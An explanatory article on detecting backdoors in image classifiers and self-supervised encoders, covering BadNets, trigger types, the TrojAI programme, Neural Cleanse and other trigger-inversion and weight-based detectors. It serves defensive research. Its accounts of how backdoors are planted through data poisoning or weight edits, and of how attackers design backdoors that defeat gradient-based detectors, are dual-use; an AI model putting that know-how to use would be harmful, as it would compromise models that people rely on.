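# Detecting backdoors in trained vision models: supervised classifiers, self-supervised encoders and the open problems

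## What a backdoored vision model is and what a detector has to decide

A backdoor, which many researchers call a trojan, is a behaviour that an attacker plants in an image-recognition model and that appears only when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model's owner doesn't know the trigger, and on other images the model works as expected. To detect a backdoor, a defender examines the finished model or the images that reach it, usually without knowing what the trigger looks like.

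The standard example is a road-sign detector from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced backdoors in image classifiers. Gu and colleagues trained a network on 8,612 images of US traffic to find signs and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. To make backdoored versions, they added copies of some training images with a picture about the size of a Post-it note pasted on the sign, and relabelled the stop signs in those copies "speed limit". The pasted picture is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class, which the attacker wants the model to assign to inputs containing the trigger.

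Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor takes effect. The honestly trained network had a clean accuracy of 90.0%. The networks backdoored with a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower had clean accuracies of 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, and they labelled 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. A buyer who tried them on ordinary images would probably accept all three. The bomb network's lower accuracy on speed-limit signs, 76.3% against 88.3% for the honest network, is only a weak sign of a backdoor because many other things could cause such a drop.

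In another version, the attackers gave stickered training signs random wrong labels so that the network would misclassify any sign with a yellow square on it. Accuracy on stickered signs fell to 1.3%. The clean network still classified 82.0% of the same images correctly, so the sticker alone lowers accuracy by about eight points and the backdoor accounts for the rest of the drop. Gu and colleagues also put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

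Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write the two measures as

$$\mathrm{CA} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}}],$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ a test image with true label $y$, and $T$ the operation that adds the trigger. There is a small trap in the second formula. If the test images include members of the target class, a correct answer on those counts as a successful attack. With ten equally common classes, an accurate clean model and a trigger that does nothing already give an attack success rate of about 10%.

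A backdoor leaves traces inside the network, even though ordinary testing misses it. In a toy experiment with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that responded specifically to the trigger. In the road-sign networks, they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. But they found those neurons by comparing average activations on clean and triggered images, which a defender without the trigger can't do. Much of the work on detection tries to overcome this limitation.

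### Routes in, and kinds of trigger

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government programme on backdoor detection, distinguishes three places where a backdoor can enter. An attacker can poison the training data, as in the road-sign case. Someone with access to the model file can alter the weights directly. An attacker can also build the behaviour into the architecture, such as in an activation function or a pooling layer. The programme excluded architectural backdoors on the grounds that a buyer can compare the network's definition with the published design and ask about any difference.

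Triggers vary more than the sticker suggests.

- A patch is a compact shape added to part of the image, like the yellow square.
- A faint overlay blends a second pattern into the picture, and in Chen and colleagues' *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) 115 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 97%.
- A warp bends the image slightly along a smooth field, a change that people rarely notice and networks pick up easily, according to Nguyen and Tran's *WaNet* (2021).
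- A colour filter shifts the whole picture, for example towards sepia.
- A semantic trigger is an ordinary feature of the scene, such as a red car or a pair of glasses, so the attacker has no need to edit the image at all.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, gives an example of a semantic trigger in *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*. A model is meant to tell soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but a backdoor makes it label anyone wearing a military patch a civilian. IARPA adds that a trigger has to be rare in normal use. Otherwise the backdoor would activate often enough for someone to notice.

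The kind of trigger matters because detectors make assumptions about it. Many search for a compact region of pixels that drastically changes the output, but Reese and colleagues point out that a colour filter breaks this assumption because it covers the whole image. Triggers also differ in which classes they affect. A global trigger sends images of every class to the target class, while a class-conditional trigger works only on images from one source class. To restrict the trigger to that class, the programme's engineers also added it to training images of other classes and kept their correct labels. A detector that assumes the trigger works on images of every class can miss such a backdoor. Some of the programme's models had as many as four triggers, each with its own source and target.

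### Encoders and downstream classifiers

Many vision systems begin with an encoder, a network that turns an image into a vector of numbers called features. The encoder has no output classes of its own. Developers often train encoders by self-supervised learning, which uses images without human labels. A common method is to alter the same image in two ways and train the network to produce similar vectors for both versions. Someone else can then train a downstream classifier on the encoder's vectors for a particular task, with far fewer labelled images than a full network would need.

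Reese and colleagues describe BadEncoder, one of the first attacks on self-supervised learning. The attacker plants a backdoor in the encoder, and it carries over to several downstream tasks. Abbasi and colleagues count compromised encoders among the supply-chain threats because people who fine-tune a published encoder can inherit a backdoor they never had the chance to see in any training data.

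*BadNets* contains an early example of this with an ordinary classifier. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US sign network, kept its convolutional layers, and retrained the remaining three layers from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs, which fall into five classes instead of the three used for US signs. On clean images, the new network's accuracy was 74.9%, slightly higher than the 72.7% of a counterpart built from a clean US network. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the counterpart. The backdoor was weakened but survived the retraining, and accuracy on clean Swedish images did not reveal it.

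The basic definitions do not apply directly to an encoder. An encoder has no output classes, so a detector has no target class to test for, and attack success rate can be measured only once someone has attached a downstream classifier. The closest equivalent inside the encoder is that triggered images of quite different things end up with similar vectors, close to those of the attacker's chosen target.

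### Two meanings of "supervised"

The word "supervised" can describe either the model under inspection or the detector. A supervised classifier is trained on labelled images. A supervised detector, here called a learned detector, is trained on a collection of models, each labelled clean or backdoored.

In Reese and colleagues' account, a typical learned detector computes summary numbers from each model's weights, such as means, norms and eigenvalues, and trains a standard classifier, such as a random forest, to separate clean models from backdoored ones. Other detectors don't need a collection of labelled models. Neural Cleanse, for example, tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class and looks for an outlier. Whether a detector is supervised is independent of whether the models it inspects were trained with supervision. One could train a learned detector on encoders labelled as clean or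 backdoored, even if the encoders themselves were trained without labelled images, or run Neural Cleanse on an ordinary supervised classifier, which is what it was designed for.

### What the defender has to work with

Two detectors with the same published score may require very different things from the person running them. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and recorded what each one assumes. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a model after training, when the defender has had no control over how it was trained.

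Access to the model is the most obvious difference. In the white-box case, as Abad and colleagues define it, the defender has the weights, the training procedure and the training data. In the black-box case, the defender can only submit images and read the outputs, which rules out any method that examines weights or computes gradients. Everything between is grey-box. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository usually has grey-box access, with the weights but not the training data.

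Abad and colleagues treat access to a small trusted set of clean images as a standard assumption in the field, because defenders need it to measure clean accuracy and as a baseline for spotting anomalies. They object to defences that need the original clean training data, since people who download models seldom have it, and suggest that designers use other images from the same distribution. Some methods also require poisoned examples, a demanding requirement for a defender who doesn't know whether there was an attack.

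Reference models often take the most work to obtain. A learned detector needs a whole collection of them, often trained from scratch, which Abad and colleagues consider unrealistic for large models or datasets. If the suspect model is a fine-tuned copy of a known clean one, that single reference lets the defender subtract one set of weights from the other and study only the difference, which Reese and colleagues say makes detection significantly easier.

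### The decisions, and why the first is hard to pin down

Model-level detection determines whether a model contains a backdoor, which a buyer needs to know when deciding whether to deploy it. A defender may also want to know which class the backdoor targets. The *Trojan Detection Challenge*, a research competition, had one task for identifying the target class in networks already known to contain backdoors and another for reconstructing the trigger. Input-level detection checks a single image for a trigger, typically while the model is in use, so it can help even an owner who has no alternative to a suspect model.

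Error rates for the two levels are not comparable, because one counts models and the other counts images. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean models may be usable, but one that wrongly flags 1% of clean images raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average on a camera that processes ten images a second.

Deciding whether a model is backdoored is difficult because backdoors are hard to define. Reese and colleagues define a trojan as something in a network that makes it act in a specific way when a specific trigger appears, but they concede that if a network consistently misclassifies some category, a tester may not be able to tell a backdoor from poor training. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered after training in just the way needed to make an untampered network fail, can also look the same from the outside as a triggered backdoor. Some clean models also have stable, trigger-like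 weaknesses, called natural backdoors. A detector can therefore correctly find a small change that flips a model's output but wrongly conclude that someone planted it.

This made false positives a major issue throughout the US programme, and the research teams had to build filters to remove them. The engineers who made the test models tried to reduce the problem by making the models as accurate, and as robust to adversarial examples, as they reasonably could. As a result, the tampered and untampered test models differ more clearly than a buyer should expect in practice, where many untampered models are mediocre.

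### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each model a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which a model is flagged as backdoored. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that do. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it.

AUC, the "area under the curve", summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. The curve plots true positive rate against false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to chance, and an AUC of 1 means every backdoored model scores higher than every clean one.

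Cross-entropy applies when the number is meant as a probability. For $N$ models, with $y_i = 1$ for a backdoored model and $0$ for a clean one, and $p_i$ the detector's stated probability of a backdoor, it is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big].$$

Lower is better, and a detector that gives 0.5 every time scores 0.693.

AUC and cross-entropy can disagree badly. Suppose a detector examines fifty backdoored and fifty clean models, and gives every backdoored one a probability of 0.98 and every clean one 0.90. The ranking is perfect, so the AUC is 1. The cross-entropy is about 1.16, much worse than giving every model 0.5, because the detector assigns a 90% probability of a backdoor to models that have none. At a threshold of 0.5 it flags all hundred models. At 0.95 it makes no mistakes, but the user would need some labelled models to find that threshold.

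The US programme ran into a milder form of this. It first ranked teams by cross-entropy, and Reese and colleagues report that the early detectors were often right at a threshold of 0.5 but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Teams spent significant time on calibration. They also learned to clip extreme values, which makes sense because giving a clean model a 0.999 probability of being backdoored produces a loss of 6.9, while 0.9 produces only 2.3. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), a message from NIST, the US standards institute that ran the tests, lists two teams with what appear to be cross-entropies of 0.399 and 0.414 and AUCs of about 0.895. If so, given a clean model and a backdoored one, each detector ranked them in the wrong order roughly one time in ten.

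The programme eventually made AUC its main measure. That was reasonable for comparing research methods, but a buyer judging a single model needs a threshold, which AUC does not supply.

### The TrojAI programme

Much of the evidence on model-level detection comes from IARPA's TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) programme. According to the IARPA programme page, the goal is software that can detect trojans quickly, accurately and robustly before anyone deploys the model. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover more kinds of AI and the removal of backdoors. The final report is dated 23 January 2026.

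TrojAI proceeded in rounds. For each one the test team, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), built a set of models, roughly half of them backdoored, and research teams submitted detectors. Over the whole programme the test team produced 19,264 models, including language models, malware classifiers and game-playing agents. Reese and colleagues give these counts for the vision rounds on detection:

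| Round | Training models | Test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 144 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 288 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 216 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 144 | 144 |
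| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 185 | 180 |

The early image rounds used synthetic scenes of a traffic sign on a street background, with a coloured polygon or a colour filter as the trigger. In the object-detection rounds, where a model draws boxes around several objects in one picture, a trigger could make a box vanish or move, or make the model mislabel an object.

The training models were public, but the test models stayed on NIST's machines. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages that ran there without a network connection, so nobody could study a test model by hand. A team could still learn something about the test set by submitting roughly every twelve hours and keeping whatever changes raised its score. The holdout models were meant to catch this. Even so, NIST warns on the leaderboard site that a score indicates performance only on the dataset behind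 it and does not measure a detector's general quality.

The test team released fewer training models over time, and in some later rounds only one clean and one backdoored model, to find out whether a detector could adapt to a new kind of model from very few examples.

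## Reconstructing the trigger from a trained classifier

A defender with a suspect classifier and some clean images can use optimisation to search for a trigger: one small change that makes the classifier assign all the images to the same class. Researchers call this trigger inversion. Such a change may well exist in a backdoored model, because the attacker trained the model to respond to one.

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) turned this idea into a complete test for backdoors. Many later methods modify one of its steps.

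### Neural Cleanse, step by step

Suppose a backdoor sends images of every class to class $t$. Let $|T|$ be the size of its trigger, and let $\delta_i$ be the smallest change that sends images of all other classes to class $i$. Wang and colleagues expect that

$$\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_i .$$

The left-hand inequality follows from the definitions. The trigger is a change that works, so the smallest such change can't be larger than the trigger. But the claim that every other class needs a much bigger change is an assumption. It fails if the attacker chose a large trigger, or if some untouched class is easy to reach.

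To search for a trigger, the defender needs a general way to describe one. Neural Cleanse uses a pattern $\Delta$, which gives a colour for each pixel, and a mask $m$, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. Applying them to an image $x$ produces

$$A(x,m,\Delta)_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c},$$

where $i,j$ is the pixel's position and $c$ the colour channel. At a mask value of 1 the pattern replaces the pixel, and at 0 the pixel stays as it was. The attacks that Wang and colleagues studied used only 0 and 1, but allowing values in between lets the defender use gradient descent.

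For a candidate target class $y_t$, the defender then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 \qquad \text{for } x \in X,$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $X$ the set of clean images and $\ell$ the cross-entropy loss. The first term is small when the altered images land in class $y_t$. The second is the sum of the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels the trigger covers. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that more than 99% of the images ended up in the candidate class.

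The defender repeats this for every class and gets one mask size per class. The last step is to check whether any of them is unusually small. If $s_i$ is the mask size for class $i$ and $\tilde{s}$ is the median size, the anomaly index is

$$a_i = \frac{|s_i - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{median}_j\,|s_j - \tilde{s}|}.$$

The median in the denominator is called the median absolute deviation. It is a measure of spread that one extreme value barely affects. The constant 1.4826 scales it to match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median mask size.

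In an invented example, a model has ten classes with mask sizes of 12, 58, 62, 65, 66, 68, 70, 71, 74 and 77. The median is 67. The distances from it are 55, 9, 5, 2, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7 and 10, and their median is 4.5. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 6.67, so the first class has an index of 55/6.67, or about 8.2. The class with the next smallest mask, 58, has an index of only 1.3, so the test flags only the first class.

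If the 12 were instead 50, a value that could easily occur in a clean model, the median and the median absolute deviation would not change, and the index for the first class would be 17/6.67, or about 2.5. The test would still report a backdoor. It would flag any smallest mask below about 53.7, even though the next smallest is 58.

The threshold of 2 is too low for a test applied to many classes at once. Wang and colleagues justify it by saying that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, but about 2.3% of values in a normal distribution lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. With ten independent classes, the chance that at least one falls that low is about 21%, and it rises with the number of classes. This is only a rough guide, because real mask sizes are neither independent nor exactly normal. Natural backdoors can cause further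 false alarms in clean models.

### What the original experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They made four by poisoning the training data with a white square covering roughly 1% of the image. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, were face-recognition models from an earlier attack in which each trigger was designed to excite particular neurons. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2.

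That score is perfect, but it covers only twelve models. In a model that recognises 1,283 people from YouTube videos, the search also flagged 23 classes that no attacker had targeted, along with the true target. A normal distribution would put about 29 of the 1,283 classes beyond the threshold, so a total of 24 isn't surprising. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra classes really are easier to attack and that repairing them lowers accuracy by less than 1%. This is a fair answer for an owner who plans to repair the model anyway, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which class the attacker targeted.

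The recovered triggers resembled the originals in some models much more than in others. These are their sizes, measured by the sum of the mask:

| Model | Classes | Original trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
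| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the four poisoned models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same corner as the white square. In the two Trojan models, it appeared somewhere else and looked different. Because the loss penalises larger changes, the optimiser had found a smaller change with the same effect.

A recovered trigger can be good evidence of a backdoor and still differ substantially from the attacker's, which matters if the defender wants to use it for a repair. In the Trojan Square model, Wang and colleagues switched off 30% of the neurons in one layer, starting with those that responded most strongly to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who checked the repair with the recovered trigger would have thought it had mostly worked. Retraining the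 model to label images with the recovered trigger correctly reduced the original trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

A person may also want to identify the trigger by looking at the recovered image. An interpretability competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, tested this with 100 survey participants and 16 backdoors planted in a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Participants often recognised recovered patches but rarely recognised style triggers, which change the look of the whole image. Because all the backdoors were in one network, the results are better evidence of how recognition varies between kinds of trigger than between models.

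### Backdoors that affect only one source class

Neural Cleanse searches for a change that makes the classifier give images of every class the same target label. If the attacker's trigger only causes cars to be labeled as trucks, the search still has to find a change that also causes cats, ships and frogs to be labeled as trucks, and that change may be no smaller than the one it would find for a clean class.

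Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, search separately for every pair of source class $s$ and target class $t$. Despite the title, doing without the training set isn't the main difference from Neural Cleanse, which worked equally well when Wang and colleagues gave it half of the test images instead. What Xiang and colleagues drop is the assumption that the trigger affects all classes. They also drop the mask, and look for a perturbation $v$ that they add to the image:

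$$\min_v\; d(v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} \mathbf{1}\big[f([x+v]_c) = t\big] \ge \pi .$$

Here $d$ measures the perturbation's size, $D_s$ is the set of clean images from the source class, and $[\cdot]_c$ keeps pixel values in their valid range. The constraint requires at least a fraction $\pi$ of the images to switch to class $t$, and the experiments used $\pi = 0.8$. Gradient descent can't directly optimize the number of switched images, so the search raises the average probability of class $t$ instead. It starts from a zero perturbation and stops once enough images have switched, which keeps the perturbation small without a penalty weight to tune.

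A model with $K$ classes has $K(K-1)$ pairs, so ten classes give 90 sizes to compare instead of ten. Xiang and colleagues take the reciprocal of each size, so that a suspiciously small perturbation becomes a large number $r$. A backdoor with one target class can account for at most $K-1$ of these numbers. They therefore set aside the $K-1$ largest and fit a distribution to the rest, allowing for the fact that they cut off its upper end. If $G$ is the fitted cumulative distribution, the p-value for the largest number is

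$$p = 1 - G(r_{\max})^{K(K-1)} .$$

The exponent corrects for picking the most extreme of many values, which the fixed threshold in Neural Cleanse doesn't do. With 90 pairs, if the largest reciprocal exceeds 99.9% of the fitted distribution, the p-value is 8.6% and the detector raises no alarm at the usual 5% level. If it exceeds 99.99%, the p-value is 0.9% and the detector raises an alarm.

Two classes can also be close together in a clean model, as cars and trucks often are, so a small perturbation will move images between them. One version of the detector uses the model's existing mistakes to estimate how much this closeness reduces the perturbation's size, and adds that amount back.

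The experiments used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and 25 networks in each of four groups. Xiang and colleagues ran five versions of their detector and four of Neural Cleanse on them:

| Models | Pairwise search | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Four-pixel trigger, one source class | 92–100% detected | 36–56% detected |
| Faint whole-image trigger, one source class | 92% detected | 16–64% detected |
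| Faint whole-image trigger, nine source classes | 100% detected | 88–100% detected |
| Clean | 0% flagged | 4–28% flagged |

In the two rows with whole-image triggers, Neural Cleanse did well when the trigger worked on all nine possible source classes and badly when it worked on only one, though the form of the trigger was the same. The false-alarm rate on clean models is consistent with the rough estimate of 21% given above for ten classes.

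The comparison favours the newer method because its designers chose the attacks, which use the small additive perturbations it searches for. Twenty-five clean models are also too few to establish a low false positive rate, because no false alarms in 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

Identifying the source class was harder than identifying the target. Backdoors trained on a single source class often also work on similar classes, which Xiang and colleagues call "collateral damage". When their detector picked the wrong source class, the trigger also sent more than 88% of that class's images to the target.

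A trigger that is a visible object, such as a tennis ball beside a dog, needs a different search because it isn't a small perturbation. Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, fix a small square in the image and optimise only its contents. For each pair of source and target classes, they measure the largest share of source images that the square can cause the classifier to label as the target. A high share suggests a backdoor, since part of the trigger object is often enough to activate it. A pair without a backdoor should need a larger area.

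Fixing the square avoids having to find the mask and the pattern together. On CIFAR-10, Xiang and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse needed a carefully chosen $\lambda$. Otherwise it produced either a small mask that didn't move enough images to the target class or a large pattern unrelated to the real trigger. But the fixed square assumes that the trigger works anywhere in the picture, which is likely if the attacker placed the object in different positions during training.

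### Triggers that a mask and pattern can't describe

A mask and a pattern describe a sticker well, but they are a poor fit for a colour filter. A filter that blends 30% brown into every pixel of a 32 × 32 image can be written in the formula, but its mask has a size of about 307, compared with 16 for a 4 × 4 square, so the penalty on mask size pushes the search away from it. A warp is an even worse fit because it moves pixels that are different in every image, so no single pattern can reproduce it.

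FeatureRE, which Reese and colleagues describe in the TrojAI final report, relaxes the assumption that the trigger is a fixed set of pixels. It searches in the model's internal features as well as in the image. It assumes that triggered images share certain feature values whatever they depict, and so lie on a flat surface in feature space, at right angles to the features the model uses for its normal task. A warp can look different in each image and still produce these shared values. Reese and colleagues report 93% detection accuracy on several image datasets, with attacks that included patches and warps. They caution that methods based on internal features may transfer less well between architectures.

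UNICORN relaxes the assumption that the defender knows what form the trigger takes. It treats every trigger as a substitution in some representation of the image. A patch replaces pixel values, and another trigger might replace frequency values. The search optimises the mask, the pattern and the transformation into that representation together. Reese and colleagues report that the recovered triggers had an average attack success rate of 95.6% across eight attacks. This shows that the search can find inputs that work on backdoored models, but it isn't a detection rate, because a flexible search may also find effective triggers in clean models.

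BTI-DBF first separates out the benign features, which the model needs to classify clean images correctly. It then looks for a change to the image that leaves these features alone and disturbs the rest. The defender doesn't have to guess the trigger's shape or run a separate search for each possible target class. The method still depends on the model's benign and backdoor features being reasonably separate.

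Other researchers have restricted the search further. TopoTrigger, from the TrojAI team at the research institute SRI, penalises triggers made of many disconnected pieces. This topological prior strengthens the assumption that the trigger is a compact patch. It helps because optimisers tend to return scattered specks of colour that cause misclassification but don't resemble anything an attacker would use. Another loss term pushes repeated searches towards different answers, so the defender has several candidates and doesn't rely on the first being the real trigger. This is useful when the target class is unknown.

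TopoTrigger also replaces the outlier test with a learned detector based on each candidate's shape, colour and effect on the model's labels. This removes the need for a hand-picked threshold but again requires a collection of labelled models. Reese and colleagues report that accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models.

### Results on the TrojAI image classifiers

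Reese and colleagues list these results for trigger inversion in the image-classification rounds, with the AUC first and the cross-entropy in brackets:

| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 (0.30) | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 (0.34) | 0.71 (6.19) | 0.88 (0.47) |
| December 2020 | 0.92 (0.32) | 0.65 (1.54) | 0.91 (0.37) |
| February 2021 | 0.90 (0.32) | 0.61 (1.35) | 0.93 (0.34) |
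| September 2022 | – | – | 0.86 (0.48) |

Three teams applied trigger inversion to the same models, and their AUCs in February 2021 ranged from 0.61 to 0.93. The details of the search and of the final decision evidently matter a great deal, so a detection rate reported for trigger inversion means little unless the implementation is named.

Indiana's cross-entropies are worse than its AUCs suggest. All three are above 0.693, the score for giving every model a probability of 0.5. A detector would average 6.19 if it assigned the correct answer a probability of 0.2% on every model. Since Indiana ranked models better than chance in that round, it must have assigned probabilities close to 1 to many wrong answers.

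The best results are good, but the teams achieved them under favourable conditions. In the 2020 and 2021 rounds, they had about a thousand labelled models to tune their detectors on, far more than someone checking a single downloaded classifier would have. The September 2022 round supplied only 288, and SRI's AUC was lower. The smaller training set may be part of the reason, but the models were also different, and we can't separate the two effects from the scores alone.

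### Where inversion breaks down

A trigger can be too large to detect this way. Wang and colleagues increased the white square in the traffic-sign model from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16 pixels. Once it grew beyond 14 × 14, about 19% of the image, the recovered mask was as big as those of the clean classes and the anomaly index fell below the threshold. The limit was 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for YouTube faces. It depends on the size of the masks recovered for clean classes, which tend to be larger when there are many classes. Wang and colleagues note that people can spot large triggers more easily, though this is much less true of colour filters than of white squares.

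Triggers that vary with the input cause a different problem. Neural Cleanse looks for one mask and one pattern that work on all the images, and for these triggers there may be no such pair. Searching in feature space helps only if the different triggers have a similar effect inside the model. Reese and colleagues say that the search generally requires a trigger that is consistent and small in feature space, and that it also works less well when the trigger looks like ordinary image content.

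Several backdoors in one model can defeat the outlier test even if the search succeeds. Wang and colleagues planted separate triggers for different target classes in the traffic-sign model. When more than 8 of the 43 classes were affected, small masks were no longer unusual and the test became unreliable. For handwritten digits, the test worked with at most 3 of the 10 classes affected. The search still recovered the right trigger for each affected class, so someone inspecting the results could have noticed the backdoors.

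Several triggers for the same class complicate repair more than detection, since finding one is enough to reject the model. When Wang and colleagues planted nine squares in different positions, all with the same target, one run found and removed only one of them. After three rounds of searching and retraining, all nine had success rates below 5%.

An attacker who knows the defender will use gradients to search for a trigger can also design the backdoor to make that search fail, as one TrojAI team demonstrated.

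The remaining limit is running time. Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class on the YouTube model, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes on one graphics card. For the largest face models, a full scan could take 17 days. Wang and colleagues cut the YouTube scan to 1.3 hours by stopping each search early and continuing only with the most promising classes, and the shorter scan still found the target class.

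Stopping early risks missing the target class. Reese and colleagues show a TrojAI model in which the target class's mask remained larger than many others until the fifth round of optimisation. To reduce this risk, K-Arm, a method from the Purdue team, chooses which class to work on next based on both how small its mask is and how fast it is shrinking. It also picks with some randomness, so that a class with a slow start can still be selected later. K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62–99% compared with methods that search every class in full.

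Searching for backdoors that affect only one source class takes much more computation, because the number of searches grows with the square of the number of classes. The YouTube model has about 1.6 million pairs of source and target classes, and checking them all at 14.6 seconds each would take about nine months. Wang and colleagues suggested a divide-and-conquer search that would need far fewer runs, but they left its evaluation to future work and tested the pairwise version only on handwritten digits. *Trojan Model Detection Using Activation Optimization* (Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed, 2023) presents a detector that doesn't reconstruct the trigger, citing the computation needed to search all pairs and the risk of finding triggers that don't exist. An encoder has no classes to search over, so reconstructing a trigger from one needs a different objective.

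## Detecting a backdoor from weights and outputs without reconstructing a trigger

Trigger inversion can take hours per model, and it fails when the trigger doesn't fit the form the search allows. Other detectors look instead for side effects of the backdoor in a model's weights or outputs. Some check whether one class in a single model looks unusual, while others learn from a collection of labelled models how clean and backdoored ones differ.

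### How a backdoor can change the last layer

Most image classifiers end with a linear layer. It takes a vector of features $h$ and computes a score for each class $i$, called a logit:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is the row of weights for class $i$ and $b_i$ is its bias. The model chooses the class with the highest logit. Suppose a trigger shifts the features from $h$ to $h + \delta$. For the backdoor to work, the target class $t$ has to beat every other class $j$ by some margin $\Delta$:

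$$(w_t - w_j)\cdot h + (w_t - w_j)\cdot \delta + (b_t - b_j) \ge \Delta .$$

If the image's true class is $j$, the first term is usually negative, so the other two have to make up for it. Training can do this by making the target's weights larger, turning them towards $\delta$ or raising the target's bias.

Which of these happens depends on the network and the attack. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined the last layers of several backdoored networks. In three of them, the target class had clearly larger weights than the other classes. A ResNet-18 with a blended trigger instead had its largest bias on the target class. Two networks using PreactResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, showed only a longer tail of low weights.

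The simplest detector looks for large weights. Reese and colleagues describe a version from the TrojAI team at the University of California San Diego. In most common architectures the features reaching the last layer are never negative, so positive weights can only raise a logit. The target class has to accept triggered images of everything, and its row accumulates positive weights as a result. The detector adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which compares the gap below the largest sum with the whole range:

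$$Q = \frac{s_{(1)} - s_{(2)}}{s_{(1)} - s_{(K)}} ,$$

where $s_{(1)}$, $s_{(2)}$ and $s_{(K)}$ are the largest, second-largest and smallest row sums.

In an invented example, nine of ten classes have row sums from 3.0 to 4.2, and the tenth has 6.5. $Q$ is 2.3/3.5, or 0.66, because the gap between the highest class and the next makes up most of the range. If a second backdoor raised another class to 6.3, $Q$ would fall to 0.06 and the test would miss both backdoors. Row sums also vary naturally between architectures and datasets, and Reese and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from a collection of labelled models.

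### Searching for each class's strongest response

MM-BD, a 2024 method by some of the researchers who developed the pairwise search for triggers, uses the whole network. For each class $c$ it estimates the largest margin by which that class can beat all others on any input:

$$m_c = \max_x \Big[ z_c(x) - \max_{k \ne c} z_k(x) \Big] .$$

For each class, MM-BD uses gradient ascent from random noise to search for the input with the largest margin, so the defender needs no clean images. If one class has an unusually large maximum margin, MM-BD reports a backdoor with that class as the target. The input that reaches the maximum doesn't have to resemble the trigger, so the method can in principle handle patches, warps and colour changes. It still assumes that the attack makes the target's logit abnormally high.

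FreeEagle also works without images and runs a similar search with less computation. It cuts the network partway through and optimises artificial inputs to the later part, so gradients don't have to pass through the early layers. For each class, it finds the input that maximises that class's logit, then looks for an outlier among the results.

BARBIE, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, also works on the later part of the network. Its statistic, the relative competition score, is meant to measure how separable clean and backdoored models are in their internal features. The defender compares a suspect model's score with boundaries set using clean models. BARBIE determines whether a model has a backdoor but doesn't identify the target class.

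Cai and colleagues proposed randomised channel shuffling, which requires no optimisation. They reorder a network's channels at random and look for a class whose outputs respond differently from the others. They assume that triggers and ordinary image content depend on the channels in different ways.

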